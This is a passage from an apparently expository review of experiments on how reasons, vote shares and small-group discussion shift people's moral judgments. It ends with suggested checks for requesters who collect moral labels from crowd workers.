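The dilemma and the timing may also have limited the effect of the reasons. Most people who have just decided whether to smother a baby to save several adults have already thought of the main considerations on both sides. Participants then chose again immediately, without time to reflect. Ahmadi lists both points as limitations and suggests delaying the second choice, for example by 24 hours.

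### Policy questions on Mechanical Turk

Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, used the same steps in a larger experiment, asking each of 3,001 Mechanical Turk workers about one of five policy issues. They chose issues less prominent than gun control or the death penalty so that fewer people would arrive with fixed opinions. They took eight reasons for each side from interest groups and websites such as procon.org. Most of the issues have a moral side, though they are not purely moral, and none has an answer key.

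Of the 1,000 workers who read reasons for both sides, 85 changed their position, as did 208 of the 2,001 who read reasons for only one side. The table shows how these changes affected the share of workers who supported each position.

| Position | Opposing reasons: before | After | Both sides: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow fracking for natural gas | 32.7% | 34.2% | 30.2% | 29.2% |
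| Allow animal testing for science | 63.8% | 59.6% | 62.6% | 64.3% |
| Use drone strikes overseas | 72.4% | 72.9% | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Support the gold standard | 50.7% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 44.6% |
| Support standardized tests in schools | 49.7% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 46.7% |

On fracking, workers who read opposing reasons switched positions significantly more often than those who read affirming ones. But the overall split moved by only 1.5 points, because switches in the two directions largely canceled out. A requester who compared only the totals before and after an exchange could easily miss these changes.

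The exception is the gold standard, for which support fell by nine points when everyone read opposing reasons and by seven when everyone read both sides. Many of these workers may have had no settled view to defend. Of the 234 workers who read both sides, kept their position and said no reasons had guided their first choice, 72 had answered about the gold standard, more than for any other issue. This fits the idea that reasons persuade best when they are new to the reader, but evidence from one issue can't establish it.

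### Are people biased in favor of their own side's reasons?

Workers who kept their position rated reasons on a scale from 1 to 9. Affirming reasons scored 1.8 points higher than opposing ones when separate groups read each kind, and the gap was about the same among workers who read both. Stanley and colleagues interpret this gap as a bias that explains why so few people switched.

People can rate their own side's reasons higher without being biased. Someone who opposes fracking because of the risk to drinking water will naturally consider that a good reason. The researchers therefore looked separately at workers who said they had based their first choice on no reasons. These workers still rated their own side's reasons about 1.4 points higher, and the main result also held when the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge and for how many of the reasons were new. This is better evidence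 of bias, though people may not know, or remember, what influenced them.

The researchers also point out that the gap was missing among workers who changed position, but we would expect that even if everyone weighed the reasons fairly. Fair-minded workers will switch if they find the opposing reasons better and stay if they find them worse. Sorting workers by whether they switched therefore separates those who preferred their own side's reasons from those who didn't, whatever caused the preference.

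In many cases, workers who kept their position became more confident after reading reasons for both sides. A requester who stores only labels would miss this change. Two workers who disagree about a broken promise, exchange justifications and both keep their labels may end up disagreeing more strongly than before.

### Votes without reasons

On the Linda puzzle, a vote count without an argument persuaded nobody. Votes seem to sway everyday moral judgments more readily. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In one, a millionaire hasn't told their partner about their wealth. The researchers collected 54,827 verdicts from the forum and classified each as "at fault" or "not at fault".

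They then recruited 2,159 people through Prolific and gave each of them two dilemmas. Participants chose a verdict, rated their confidence on a four-point scale, and later answered again. Before answering again, one group saw what share of the forum agreed with them. Another saw how many people on each side had sounded certain, which a language model had judged from their comments. A third group saw both, and the control group chose a topic for the dilemma instead.

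The researchers call a judgment weakened if the participant changed the verdict or kept it with less confidence, and strengthened if the participant kept the verdict with more confidence. The table gives each outcome as a share of all judgments.

| What participants saw | Changed verdict | Same verdict, less confident | Weakened in total | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social information | 3.2% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
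| Certainty of each side | 6.6% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Vote shares | 8.9% | 7.0% | 15.9% | 11.8% |
| Vote shares and certainty | 5.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 9.9% |

Showing people vote shares tripled the rate at which they weakened their judgments, from 5.3% to 15.9%. A little over half of that increase came from changed verdicts, which rose by 5.7 percentage points. The rest came from people who kept their verdict but were less sure of it. A workflow that records only labels would miss this second group, so the effect would look about half as large.

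The vote shares also strengthened many judgments, mostly among people who learned they were in the majority. In the group that saw only vote shares, 27.3% of minority judgments weakened, compared with 7.9% of majority judgments. In the researchers' regression, the odds of weakening are about six times as high when 70% of the forum disagrees with a participant as when 30% does.

These votes came without arguments, so they gave participants no new facts or principles. Learning that many people disagree can still be a reason to reconsider, particularly if those people are less involved or have more experience of such conflicts. But many people can share the same mistake, and Chen, Shin and colleagues do not treat movement toward the majority as an improvement.

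### When the other side is certain

A confident opposing justification might persuade a worker just because its writer sounds sure. When participants saw only how certain each side was, they were less likely to weaken their judgments if more people on their own side were certain, and more likely to do so if more people on the other side were. A rise of 20 percentage points in the share of certain people multiplied the odds of weakening by about 0.6 when it was on the participant's own side and by about 1.5 when it was on the other side.

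When participants also saw the vote shares, certainty on their own side was still associated with less weakening, with an odds ratio of about 0.7 for the same 20 points. The odds ratio for certainty on the other side fell to 1.1 and was no longer distinguishable from no effect. Chen, Shin and colleagues conclude that people use the confidence of those who agree with them but give little weight to their opponents' confidence. If so, certainty could help a minority resist pressure, or keep a mistaken judgment from being corrected.

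The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than it looks. One effect was significant and the other was not, but this doesn't show that they differ in size. The published standard errors suggest that the difference is not significant unless the two estimates are strongly correlated. In addition, the researchers randomized which kinds of information participants saw but not how certain the two sides were. A dilemma in which one side sounds very sure may have a clearer answer, and people who choose that answer might keep it even without seeing how certain anyone was.

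The comparison between vote shares and no social information is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned. But requesters can't use it to judge whether votes or reasons change moral labels more, because the experiment included no reasons. Comparing the 8.9% who changed their verdict after seeing votes with the 7% in Tehran who switched after reading opposing reasons doesn't settle the question either, because the people were different and the dilemmas were very different. A stored justification could also affect a moral label partly by revealing disagreement.

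### How often judgments change on their own

In the control group, 3.2% of verdicts changed within minutes, but many more change over a longer period. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, asked people to judge the same six dilemmas three times, about a week apart. In each dilemma, a character could sacrifice one person to save others. Participants rated whether the character should do it from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), and saw no arguments between sessions. The characters' names changed each time to make participants less likely to remember their earlier answers.

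Among the 241 people who completed all three rounds and passed the attention checks, 14% of judgments crossed the midpoint of the scale between the first and second rounds, and 12% between the second and third. The 14% average covers a range from 6%, for the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs, to 20%, for the case of diverting poisonous gas toward one worker instead of five. Nearly half of the ratings changed by at least one point.

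In the first week, 11% of judgments reversed on one of the six dilemmas, which was about smothering a crying baby. In Ahmadi's Tehran experiment, 7% of people switched after reading seven opposing reasons. The comparison is loose, because the samples and answer formats differed and people remember an answer better after a few minutes than after a week. Still, a workflow that collects second labels a week later could record more reversals than Ahmadi's experiment did, even if nobody read the arguments.

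People who had reversed a judgment once had much higher odds of reversing it again in the next round (odds ratio 7.6). If they had changed their minds for good reasons during the week, perhaps after talking to a friend, the new judgments should have lasted. Scores on a questionnaire about openness to contrary evidence did not predict who would change. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, a later article on the same question, adds that enjoyment of thinking and performance on a test of cognitive reflection did not predict it either. People who said they had changed their mind after more thought or a discussion accounted for only a small share of the changes.

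Moral judgments are also unstable outside strange dilemmas. Rehren reanalyzed people's ratings of general moral statements, such as the claim that hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. Depending on the type of statement, 13% to 20% of judgments reversed over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year.

Random changes can also look like persuasion by the majority. Suppose 90% of workers have a settled view that an act is wrong and 10% that it isn't, but each gives the opposite answer 7% of the time. If they answer twice, 13% of labels will change, close to the retest figures. In the first round, 15.6% will answer "not wrong", and two-fifths of these workers hold the majority view. In the second, 42% of those who said "not wrong" will switch, compared with 8% of those who said "wrong". A requester who had shown each worker an opposing argument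 between rounds might conclude that arguments against the act were five times as persuasive as arguments defending it, although nobody's view had changed.

Researchers can measure how often labels change by chance by having a control group relabel after the same delay without seeing an argument. The delay has to match because the amount of random change depends on it. Asking everyone again a week later would also help, since a label changed for a good reason should be more likely to last than one changed by chance.

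### What giving reasons does by itself

Having to write a justification may make workers more careful on factual items. On moral items, it may also change which considerations they rely on.

*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, reports three experiments with Mechanical Turk workers, US undergraduates and Prolific participants in the UK. Thinking about reasons had no visible effect on what participants chose in dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which an act breaks a rule against harming someone but saves more people. The researchers suspected that this measure combines several influences and could hide a change in one.

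They separated the influences with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. Let $C$ be the probability that the consequences decide the answer. If they don't, a moral norm decides it with probability $N$. If neither does, the person chooses not to act with probability $I$. In a trolley-type dilemma, the probability of choosing to act is then

$$C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

With $C = 0.3$, $N = 0.2$ and $I = 0.5$, this is 58%. It stays at 58% if $N$ rises to 0.3 and $I$ falls to 0.43, even though people now pay more attention to the norm. To distinguish these cases, researchers also need dilemmas in which a norm requires someone to act, and dilemmas in which acting does more harm than good.

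With this wider set of dilemmas, thinking about reasons made participants more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments. PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* notes that the researchers did not control which reasons participants thought about. Rules may come to mind more easily when people have to justify themselves, since "you promised" is shorter and easier to defend than an estimate of everyone's welfare, but the experiments don't establish this.

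Asking workers for a justification may therefore change their labels even if they never exchange justifications. Workers who have to explain themselves might be more likely to say that the man who broke his promise did wrong. In MicroTalk, workers first label an item and then justify that label, so the effect would appear mainly in the final label and on later items. A requester who compared first and final labels would probably attribute the change to the opposing argument. A fair test needs one group that justifies its labels and then relabels without reading anyone else's justification.

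### Evidence that arguments can change moral views

The low switching rates come from studies in which people read a short list of reasons once. Teaching takes longer and can have a larger effect. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students in four large philosophy courses to material on the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Students read a philosophy article and attended a 50-minute discussion section, and they could also watch a related video.

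After the lesson, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Some may have given the answer they thought their teachers wanted, but campus receipts also showed a change in behavior. The share of the meat group's larger food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% before the lesson to 45% afterward, while the charity group's share stayed at 52%.

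The 14-percentage-point difference is much larger than the effect of opposing reasons in the Tehran experiment. The students had more time, met arguments that were probably new to many of them, and could raise objections. They also knew that a teacher had chosen the material. The study did not isolate which part of the lesson mattered. It shows that instruction that includes arguments can change a moral opinion, but it doesn't establish that one paragraph from a stranger would.

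Small effects can also add up across a population. *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change* (Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of long-term change from earlier modeling by Eriksson and Strimling. It starts from the observation that liberals mainly accept moral arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives also accept arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Since both groups accept arguments about harm and fairness, a position that these arguments support better than its opposite should gain supporters in both.

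The researchers measured which kinds of argument people connected with each side of an issue and compared the results with more than 40 years of US opinion polls. Positions with a greater advantage in harm and fairness arguments, such as support for gay rights, were more popular among liberals and gained support faster among both liberals and conservatives. The polls can't show that arguments caused the trends, because laws, the media and personal acquaintance with gay people also changed over those decades.

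The theory is compatible with the low rates in the experiments. Suppose people meet at random, and an argument for one position converts 3% of its opponents while an argument for the other converts 2%. Most encounters would change nobody's mind, but support for the first position would still grow from 25% to 75% after about 220 encounters per person, which is not many over several decades.

### Which way would the labels move?

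The theory predicts that when workers exchange arguments, labels will move toward whichever side has the better harm and fairness arguments, even if that side starts in the minority. If an item describes a private act that hurts nobody but disgusts many people, a worker who calls it wrong will probably appeal to purity, which persuades only some readers. A worker who calls it acceptable can ask who was harmed, and more readers will accept that as relevant. The theory therefore predicts more switches toward "acceptable" than toward "wrong".

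The prediction also depends on the workers' politics. Conservative readers are open to arguments from both sides of this item, while liberal readers are mostly open to arguments for "acceptable". A crowd with more liberals should therefore move more strongly toward "acceptable", and the same stored justifications could produce different final labels on platforms with different political mixes.

The theory does not clearly predict which way judgments about the broken promise would shift. The friend can complain of unfair treatment, and the man can say he spared a stranger from harm. Many dilemmas are hard because both sides have arguments of this kind, so workers might switch in both directions and leave the overall split almost unchanged.

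Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on exchanged justifications. Suppose workers start evenly divided, everyone reads an opposing argument, and 10% of one side and 4% of the other switch. The average switching rate is then 7%, as in Tehran, and the split moves from 50–50 to 53–47. A study would need about 600 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting that shift, and more if some workers also switch at random.

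Even if the labels moved as predicted, the requester wouldn't know whether they had improved. If workers mostly switch toward one answer, that shows only which arguments this crowd accepts. Someone who thinks morality is about harm and fairness may welcome the result, but someone who also values loyalty or purity could reasonably object that the procedure favored one side from the start.

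## What does group discussion do to moral judgments?

The people in Stanley and colleagues' experiments read reasons but could not reply to them. In a discussion, people can also ask questions, concede part of a point or compromise. Psychologists usually study the effect of discussion by having volunteers rate an act privately, discuss it in a small group, agree on a group rating if they can, and then rate it privately again. These steps resemble Schaekermann and colleagues' workflow, except that the researchers don't form groups based on disagreement and the volunteers aren't labeling data.

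### Three people and two minutes

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, ran two large experiments with the audiences of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires (3,288 people in complete groups) and a TED conference in Vancouver (582 people). The Buenos Aires audience judged four acts:

- A brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and keep it secret.
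- Parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the whole family.
- A couple end a pregnancy in its 20th week, in a country where this is legal.
- Researchers delete an artificial intelligence that has asked them not to.

The Vancouver audience judged the last of these and a company that lets parents select embryos for traits such as height and intelligence.

Everyone rated each act from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable) and rated their confidence on a similar scale. They then formed groups of three and had two minutes per act to agree on a shared rating, or write an X if they couldn't. The speakers told them that agreeing brought no advantage. In Buenos Aires, people then rated the acts again in private.

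Depending on the act, 34% to 56% of people initially chose 0 or 10, and as a result many groups began with large disagreements. Even so, the published statistics imply that about 73% of the discussions in Buenos Aires ended in agreement.

Groups with a wider range of ratings agreed less often. For a given range, groups agreed somewhat more often if the third member was near the middle, as in 0, 5 and 10, than if two members were close together, as in 0, 9 and 10. Agreement was also more likely if the middle member was confident. Most people with moderate views were less confident than people with extreme ones, but 29% of those who rated an act 5 put their confidence at 8 or higher. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays".

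### Better reasons or a go-between?

The researchers interpret these results as mediation, in which someone in the middle brings the two sides together. They contrast this with majority rule, in which the odd one out gives in to two people who already agree. Under majority rule, a group at 0, 9 and 10 should agree more easily than one at 0, 5 and 10, but they found the opposite.

To see how much ratings converge without discussion, the researchers had 98 students rate the four Buenos Aires acts twice, with an unrelated quiz in between, and combined the students into imaginary groups of three. The imaginary groups with a member near the middle also converged slightly more than the others, so random changes in people's ratings may explain part of the result. But it made no difference in the imaginary groups whether the middle member was confident, which suggests that the effect of confidence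 depends on discussion.

The middle member's first rating also had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues count this as further support for mediation, but a simple vote would always select the middle rating, whether or not the member who gave it had mediated. In a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, for example, two of the three members would prefer 9 to any lower number, and two would prefer 9 to 10.

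These results don't show whether the groups agreed because they heard better reasons. The researchers did not analyze what people said, and a good mediator may well persuade both sides with good arguments. People with extreme ratings changed their minds 45.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 12.8% among the students who rated the acts twice without talking. Discussion probably caused much of this difference, although the students were younger and had not been in the same auditorium.

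The siblings scenario is a rough test of Strimling and colleagues' theory, which predicts that discussion will make people more accepting of a private act that disgusts many but harms nobody. The average private rating rose from 2.3 to 3.0, the largest change for any of the four acts. This fits the theory, but ratings that start near zero have little room to fall, and even among the students who didn't talk, ratings that started below 5 rose by 0.27 on average.

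If a labeling task offered only "wrong" and "not wrong", these groups would have no middle rating to agree on. A group whose members rated an act 0, 5 and 10 would have to persuade one member to accept the opposite view, or stay divided. A rating scale makes agreement easier, but the requester may then record a 5 for an act on which two of the three workers hold strong, opposing views.

### Do groups accept more harm for a greater good?

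In trolley-type dilemmas, psychologists call a judgment utilitarian if the person accepts breaking a moral rule because more people benefit. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) examines whether groups make more utilitarian judgments than their members do alone. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) includes the paper's manuscript, which contains both experiments.

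The first study involved 73 people in Munich, in 16 groups of four or five. Each person privately rated 16 acts from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Some acts were killings that saved lives. Others were less dramatic, such as a journalist who, to protect a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs, hides evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder. Each group then discussed eight of the acts and had three minutes to agree on a rating for each. Afterward, everyone rated all 16 again in private.

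Groups gave more utilitarian ratings than their members gave privately, either before or after the discussion. The private ratings showed no lasting shift, and ratings of discussed acts did not differ from ratings of undiscussed ones. People seem to have accepted group ratings that didn't match their own views.

The second experiment took place on Zoom, with 70 people and eight acts. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 in private afterwards. Only the increase from the first private ratings to the group ratings was statistically significant. More than half of this small shift remained in the second private ratings, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the shift disappears.

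Keshmirian prefers the explanation that sharing a decision makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule. Participants did report less anxiety after the group stage than after the first private stage. Keshmirian also considers whether discussion led people to better reasons, but in that case the shift should have lasted. A wish to look virtuous should have made groups less utilitarian, because earlier research found that people trust those who refuse to break moral rules.

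But participants reported even less stress after the second private stage. If being in a group had relieved their stress, it should have returned when they were alone again. A simpler explanation is that they became calmer as they got used to the questions. The experiment couldn't rule this out because it had no group that answered repeatedly without discussion.

A follow-up, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, also casts doubt on the stress explanation. It separated the same three influences as the CNI model and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no different in their sensitivity to moral norms or their reluctance to act. If being in a group made breaking a rule less upsetting, we would expect groups to be less sensitive to moral norms.

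Other studies found the opposite, that discussion made judgments less utilitarian. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the share of utilitarian judgments fell from 52.9% when people answered by intuition to 43.7% after they deliberated alone and 37.0% in group discussion. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* reports that adults chose the utilitarian option less often in groups, while adolescents switched in both directions about equally. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of language models do seem to become more utilitarian, though through different mechanisms than human groups. A requester therefore can't predict which way discussion will move human labels, or correct for the shift afterwards.

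### Private ratings can converge without shifting

Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups is facilitated by interbrain synchrony*, found that discussion changed private ratings. Groups of four in Haifa considered ten dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. Members rated each dilemma privately, discussed it and agreed on a group rating, and then rated it privately again. The variance of the private ratings within a group fell from 5.9 to 3.4, and the ratings moved closer to the group's. The researchers also recorded brain activity, but synchrony between members' brains was only weakly related to convergence.

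This may be consistent with the Munich result, which concerned average ratings. If four people start at 2, 3, 6 and 7 and end at 4, 4, 5 and 5, they have moved much closer together, but their average is still 4.5. A requester who checks only the average would conclude that the discussion had no effect.

Timing may also matter. The Haifa participants gave their second private rating right after agreeing on a group rating for the same dilemma, so the group's number was fresh in their minds. The Munich participants finished all the discussions before they rated anything again. Neither experiment measured whether the changes in private ratings lasted a week.

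### When everyone already agrees

Discussion can also widen the gap between a group and people outside it. In group polarization, a group that already leans one way leans further that way after talking. For example, four people who each mildly disapprove of an act may all strongly disapprove of it after discussing it for half an hour.

Arvan describes two leading explanations in *The Dark Side of Morality*. One is that people want their group's approval and try to earn it by taking a slightly stronger position than the others. The other is that members hear new arguments, mostly for the side they already favor. Suppose four people each know two arguments against an act that the others don't know, and all four know the same single argument for it. After they share their arguments, each knows eight against and still only one for. All the arguments may be sound, but the group has heard a one-sided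 selection.

Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, looked for this effect in the same raw data from Haifa, so their results are not independent evidence. They called a group like-minded on a dilemma if all four members had started on the same side of the scale. After discussion, private ratings moved an average of 0.19 points closer to the nearest end of the eight-point scale in like-minded groups and 0.19 points away from it in mixed groups. The difference was highly significant but small. The brain measures are again of little use to a requester.

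In the much larger Buenos Aires experiment, the group's average private rating became more extreme in 41% of discussions and more moderate in 43%, but the shifts toward the middle were larger.

MicroTalk and Cicero start an exchange only after workers disagree, so each participant sees at least one reason for the other side, which makes polarization less likely. Ho and Yin's workflow also pairs workers who agree, so on moral items it would produce many like-minded pairs.

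Having a dissenter gives groups of three less protection against becoming more extreme. Schaekermann and colleagues' two-against-one groups are much like a group whose members rate an act 0, 9 and 10. Those ratings average 6.3, so if everyone settles on the middle rating, 9, the group becomes more extreme.

A dissenter may also say nothing. In about a third of the Haifa discussions that began with members on different sides, one of the sides never came up. Both sides came up in about 75% of discussions that began two against two, but only 60% of those that began three against one. Cicero's LivedIn chats open with each worker's written justification, which makes it much harder for the dissenting view to go unheard. A requester who wants to use larger groups for moral items could open discussions the same way.

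### More confident afterwards

Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran (2021), in *Moral Discourse Boosts Confidence in Moral Judgments*, found that teenagers became more confident in their moral judgments after moral discussion, even though it seems reasonable to become less sure of your view when someone you respect disagrees. Seventeen teenagers attended a weekend workshop on the ethics of genetic technology, with expert talks, group discussions and written recommendations. Another 16 attended a workshop on project management. Before and after the workshops, both groups rated how much they agreed with 35 ethical and 12 factual statements, and how confident they were in each answer.

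In the ethics workshop, average confidence in ethical answers rose from 71 to 80 on a 100-point scale, while it barely changed in the other workshop. The share of ethical answers at either end of the agreement scale also rose in the ethics workshop, from 19% to 26%.

The factual statements had correct answers, so they show how misleading the extra confidence could be. Participants in the ethics workshop ended up with fewer false beliefs than the comparison group, so they learned something, but their average confidence in the false beliefs they held rose from 43 to 69.

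The study is small, and the teenagers chose their own workshop. The statistical tests treated each answer as a separate observation, although the ethics group's 500 or so pairs of ethical answers came from 17 people. The workshop also included expert talks, so the increase can't be credited to discussion alone.

The Buenos Aires audience also became more confident after discussion, by 0.5 points on the ten-point scale in groups that agreed and 0.2 points in groups that didn't. Some of this increase may come from answering a second time. A requester shouldn't treat higher confidence after discussion as a sign that a moral label has improved, or as a reason to give a worker's label more weight.

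### Giving in to a unanimous group

People may also change a moral judgment because everyone else in the room disagrees. In *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), 103 people from a Polish university's participant pool read 20 short descriptions of behavior, such as a woman spanking her child for bad grades, and judged at home whether each person described was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later, they answered again in a laboratory. Three people working for the researchers posed as fellow participants, answered first, and always gave the opposite of the participant's original answer.

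Participants changed their judgment 43% of the time. In a second study, 138 people in virtual reality changed theirs 28% of the time. Whether they thought humans or an AI controlled the other figures made no difference.

Some of those changes would have happened without any pressure, as in Rehren's weekly retests. Bocian and colleagues also chose behavior that people find only moderately wrong, which may produce even more random changes. The first study had no group that answered again alone after two weeks, so 43% is too high an estimate of the pressure's effect. Participants also didn't give another private answer, which would have shown whether they had changed their minds or only gone along with the others.

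Earlier results are also mixed on whether people keep the majority's view in private. Keshmirian cites one study in which they did and another in which they adopted it only in public. Bocian and colleagues describe a study in which people conformed less on moral norms than on social ones.

Workers in a one-shot exchange face much less pressure than the Polish participants did, since they have one anonymous opponent and nobody watches them answer. A lone dissenter in a live group of three is in a more similar position, though Schaekermann and colleagues let workers give their final answers privately. Asking workers to agree publicly on a moral label would remove that privacy.

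### Three ways to read the same agreement

Suppose three workers disagree about whether a man was wrong to break a promise in order to help a stranger. After discussing it, they agree that he did nothing wrong. A requester could interpret this as workers correcting a mistake, compromising, or giving in to the others.

*Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* argues that good arguments should change people's minds for the better if they want to get a moral question right. Because this is hard to test without an agreed moral answer, the chapter looks at questions on which adults agree and children do not.

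In a study by Leman and Duveen, nine-year-olds compared two boys. John opens a door and smashes six cups he couldn't have known were behind it, and David breaks one cup while trying to take sweets. Most of the children thought John was naughtier. When children who disagreed talked it over in pairs, they were five times as likely to settle on David as on John.

This shows that discussion can improve a moral judgment when someone has overlooked a fact, in this case that John could not have known about the cups. Adult workers make similar mistakes when they misread an item or apply a principle inconsistently. But the new judgment counts as an improvement because adults already agree on the answer, so the example is weak evidence about questions on which adults disagree after considering the same facts.

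The same chapter recounts interviews in which people condemned sex between siblings. They gave an average of nine reasons each, and the interviewer rebutted every one, but most people kept their judgment. The chapter argues that this can be reasonable, since people may have good intuitions that they can't put into words. If so, a worker who loses an argument may have had the right label, whether or not they then change it.

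Compromise need not be a failure either. Arvan contrasts the common view that people discover moral truths by intuition or argument with a "Negotiation Model", in which people create moral truths by negotiating compromises. He suggests that this model would reduce polarization, but presents that as a hypothesis for others to test. Under the Negotiation Model, agreement among the workers might carry some moral authority. But the three workers would have negotiated only for themselves, without the friend to whom the man broke his promise or the people who will later use the labels.

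If the workers were only giving in to pressure, their agreement is better evidence about the group than about the promise. The final labels look the same in all three cases, so the requester needs other evidence to determine which one occurred.

### Checks that need no answer key

The most direct check is to ask the workers again in private after a delay and compare them with a control group that didn't discuss the item. Suppose that 20% of the workers who talked change their label right after the discussion, compared with 3% of the control group. A week later, 22% of those who talked and 12% of the control group give a label that differs from their first. The effect of the discussion has shrunk from 17 percentage points to 10, so about two-fifths of it was temporary. Pressure or a passing compromise would explain that loss better than a corrected oversight. The part that lasts could still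 come from a false claim that persuaded the workers.

The requester can also give the same item to new groups. If 60% of workers call the man's act wrong and groups of three simply adopt their initial majority's view, about 65% of the groups will call it wrong, and all ten of ten groups would do so only about 1% of the time. If all ten do, something in the item or the arguments probably favors that label. If the groups split roughly 65 to 35, their verdicts may depend mostly on who was in each group.

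New groups should come from different populations, because people with the same background may share the same moral blind spot. Successive groups of eighteenth-century Virginia planters would probably all have judged slavery acceptable, but their agreement would have shown only that the verdict was repeatable. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* describes how one such planter, Thomas Jefferson, used his considerable intellect to find reasons against emancipation.

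In a one-shot exchange, the requester can prepare a strong and a weak justification for each side, assign them to workers at random, and vary their order. Suppose 70% of workers call the act wrong when that side has the strong justification and the other side has the weak one, but only 45% do when the strengths are reversed. The quality of the writing has then moved the result by 25 points. In a live discussion, the requester can at least randomize who speaks first, since a label that changes with the order of speakers is a poor guide to what the workers think about the act.

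Finally, the requester can test whether a new fact explains the switch. Heinzelmann and colleagues point out that a moral belief may rest partly on a factual one. Someone may oppose editing the genes of human embryos because they think it causes the embryos pain, which is a factual claim even if the ethics remain disputed. In the broken promise case, a worker may switch after noticing that the stranger was in danger. The requester can check this against the item and, if it is true, point it out to new workers without giving them an argument or anyone's label. If the new workers switch about as often as the workers in the discussion did, the fact is probably enough to explain the change.

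The requester can test consistency in a similar way. If a worker excuses the man but condemns a woman who does the same thing in a matching item, the requester can show the worker both answers and ask why they differ. The worker may name a relevant difference or correct one of the labels. But if two workers accept the same facts, apply their own principles consistently and still disagree about the promise, these checks give the requester no grounds for calling either label a mistake.
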